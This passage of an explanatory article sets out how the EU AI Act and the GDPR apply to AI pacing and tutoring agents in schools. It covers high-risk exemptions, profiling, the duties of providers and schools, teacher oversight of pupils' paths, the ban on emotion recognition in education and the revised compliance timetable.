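- **Improving finished human work:** checking a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording
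- **Detecting patterns in past decisions:** flagging a teacher who suddenly marks lower, so that a person can look into it
- **A preparatory task:** drafting questions that a teacher could use to assess whether a pupil is ready for a course

The maker of a pacing agent would probably claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, arguing that the agent only suggests the next module and the teacher decides. The Commission rejects this argument because a specific recommendation about a pupil already plays a decisive role in the decision. General background information for the teacher would qualify.

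A system that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if it profiles people. The definition of profiling comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and requires automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating something about a person, such as her performance or behaviour. The pacing agent meets all three requirements because it uses a pupil's answers to predict whether she can manage quadratics, whereas a program that averages her marks makes no prediction.

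The exemption is meant for systems with no real influence on a decision. A profile is already a judgement about the pupil, and a busy teacher is likely to start from it when deciding.

Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. An adaptive exercise app builds a profile of every pupil, but the profiling rule only removes an exemption for systems covered by Annex III, so it does not affect an app that Annex III does not cover. The Commission's distinction between formative and summative evaluation therefore matters more for most AI tutors than the profiling rule does.

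The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system, under the amended text of Article 6 in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### What the maker and the school must each do

| Duty | Provider | School |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks, such as an agent that mistakes slow reading for poor maths | Watch for risks in use, suspend the system if necessary and report serious incidents |
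| Records | Write technical documentation and make the system log events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Instructions for use | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Follow the instructions and enter suitable data |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Build in the controls, or specify what the school must arrange | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to use them |
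| Informing pupils | Supply the information the school needs | Tell them that the system helps to make decisions about them |

Suppose the agent keeps a dyslexic boy on linear equations because he takes a long time to read each question. The provider should have tested for this and warned the school. If it did warn the school but nobody turned on the read-aloud setting, the school is at fault. If both did their jobs and the boy is still stuck, the logs should help them find out why.

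Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, examines how the Act works in universities and finds weaknesses. Most providers of educational AI will assess their own compliance, since the Act requires an outside assessment only when the system processes biometric data. This gives providers a lot of freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Public institutions, and private ones providing a public service such as education, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. The assessment covers how and how often the institution will use the system, whom it will affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and what the institution will do if harm occurs. Colonna fears that universities without the expertise to do this will treat the assessment as a form to fill in. A school could make it useful by identifying the pupils most at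 risk from bad pacing, such as those who read slowly or are often absent, and checking on them first.

A school can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. If the maker sells an app for practice exercises only and a school uses its scores for end-of-year grades, the school has made it a high-risk system. CDT Europe wants the Commission to specify when this happens. That would help head teachers, who may be tempted to put an app's percentage score in a school report because it is already available.

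### One teacher and thirty paths

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do five things. For a teacher with 30 pupils, each on an individual path, they might mean this:

| The overseer must be able to... | The teacher's task |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Try a unit before term, once guessing and once reading slowly. Each day, look at the pupils who have stalled or raced ahead |
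| Remain aware of automation bias | For five pupils a week, decide what each should study next before looking at the agent's choice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Find out how many questions a "mastery" score is based on, and how recent they are |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Send a pupil back to fractions, then check the next morning that the agent has not moved him on again |
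| Intervene or stop the system | Pause it for one pupil or the whole class, with another lesson ready |

The teacher can't review every decision the agent makes. In a class of 30, if the agent makes one pacing decision per pupil every two minutes, it makes 750 in a 50-minute lesson. But if each pupil changes module once a week, there are only 30 module changes to check, which takes the teacher an hour at two minutes each. A sensible school would therefore have the teacher supervise small decisions, such as pacing, live and approve module changes before they take effect.

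It should also check her record of approvals. Over a 12-week term she would review 360 module changes. If the agent were wrong about one in twenty (an invented rate), she should have rejected about 18. If she rejected none, she was probably clicking "approve" without looking, unless the agent's error rate was much lower.

Teachers also need to interpret mastery scores carefully. If the agent passes any pupil who gets at least eight out of ten questions right, a pupil who would get 70 per cent right in the long run still has about a 38 per cent chance of passing. A teacher should know this before she sets aside her impression that a pupil isn't ready.

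A teacher who stops the system with the button then has 30 pupils at up to 30 different points in the course. She will be reluctant to press it unless she has a lesson that suits all of them or worksheets for each topic.

Colonna's strongest criticism is about workload. The Act places the formal duty on the institution, but teachers will do the overseeing, and checking automated grades can take as long as marking by hand while teaching them less about their students. Teachers may also become the "crumple zone", taking the blame when something goes wrong. An hour of oversight a week is still much less work than planning 30 paths by hand, so the arrangement may be worthwhile for pacing, provided the school cuts an hour from the teacher's other duties.

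The Act requires overseers to be competent but does not require them to be qualified teachers of the subject. Still, a school would find it hard to argue that a guide who doesn't know algebra can notice when the system goes wrong, which is the first ability the Act lists for them.

The GDPR adds a protection that applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Courts and data protection authorities have interpreted this as requiring a human reviewer with real power to change the result. Making a pupil repeat a year would probably count as a significant effect, while giving her another exercise would not.

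### Boredom, distress and the emotion ban

The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions. The only exceptions are for medical or safety reasons, so parents' consent does not make such a system legal. The ban covers selling a system for this purpose as well as using one, so both the maker and the school can break it.

Colonna explains that emotion recognition here means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or body language. Legislators doubted that the technology works reliably, especially across cultures, and thought it threatened privacy and dignity. The ban probably also covers tools that assess students' attention or interest from such data.

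For agents that claim to sense how a pupil feels, the data behind the claim matters more than the wording of the advertisement:

| What the agent uses | What it infers | Probable position |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam images of a pupil's face | She is bored | Banned |
| Her tone of voice in a spoken answer | She is frustrated | Banned |
| Ten wrong answers in a minute | She is guessing | Outside the ban |
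| A typed message saying she feels useless | She is distressed | Probably outside the ban, because the words are not biometric data |
| An autistic pupil's expressions, in a tool that supports him for medical reasons | He is anxious | Possibly allowed, but perhaps high-risk |

A European school could therefore still scan typed messages for signs of harm, as England's safeguarding guidance recommends. But webcam reports on children's focus, like those one Alpha parent received, would be legally risky if software inferred the children's attention from their faces.

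A company might argue that spotting distress is a safety purpose. That argument is plausible for a tool that looks for signs of immediate danger, but much less so for one that rates the mood of 30 pupils all day in case one is in trouble. Even if a system falls within the exception, it may be high-risk, and the school must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

Under the ban, an agent can't read emotions from faces, so it may keep teaching a child who is silently close to tears. But software that mistook a frown of concentration for boredom would also pace the lesson badly. The agent can ask the child whether the lesson is too fast, and the ban doesn't stop an adult in the room from looking at her face.

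### The new timetable

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including the one on inferring emotions in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |

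The duties for education were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that date, and Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* warns that older commentary giving it is now wrong. The amending law is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline. It also softened a general duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use.

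Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, when the page was updated in October 2026.

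A school that started using an AI grading system in September 2026 can therefore use it for a full school year, and most of the following term, before the high-risk duties apply. The ban on emotion recognition and the GDPR apply in the meantime.

Companies also need to know which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Makers of pacing agents have good reason to wait for the final version, because its treatment of a "training module" could determine whether they have to build logs and override controls.

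### A compliant product and a good lesson

Critics object that the Act regulates a product and not the quality of teaching. A provider of a high-risk agent must show that it manages risks and that the agent is accurate enough for its purpose, but not that pupils learn more with the agent than with a textbook. An agent that marks algebra correctly and keeps perfect logs could therefore comply even if it explains algebra badly.

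Colonna gives the example of a system that recommends remedial maths after a student's marks fall, without accounting for her recent illness. The software may have measured the fall accurately, but a teacher would have asked where she had been. Colonna also warns that general AI standards rarely address education, so a company can meet them without considering whether its product respects a teacher's judgement.

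The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, argues in a policy brief that education needs something different from current AI regulation. In another publication, it finds a "worrying lack" of robust, independent evidence about whether AI tools in education are effective and safe. Even for grading, where the Act is strictest, Manganello, Nico and colleagues find that institutions lack systematic tools to show that an AI's assessments are valid and fair.

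The reply is that national education law covers the rest. Under Article 165 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member states are responsible for the content of teaching and the organisation of their school systems. The AI Act is a single-market law, and if it defined a good maths lesson, governments would rightly object that this was their decision. The Commission maintains only that this national power does not change which systems are high-risk.

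EU institutions have instead offered advice on teaching. National ministers adopted conclusions urging member states to protect teachers' autonomy and encourage tools with "clear pedagogical value", according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU pushes for human-centred AI in education systems*. The Commission has also updated its non-binding guidelines for teachers and school leaders to cover high-risk systems and human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

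The reply is legally sound, but it works only if a national authority examines what the software teaches. Ordinary inspections may not cover that. In England, which is outside the EU, inspectors did not mention David Game College's AI class in their report on the college.

A European education ministry could require evidence from a trial before schools buy an AI teacher agent, and its inspectors could ask to see the agent's logs. The Act already requires schools to keep the logs of a high-risk agent. That requirement does not cover an agent that only lectures and answers questions, so the ministry would need its own rule to make schools keep a record of what such an agent told their pupils.
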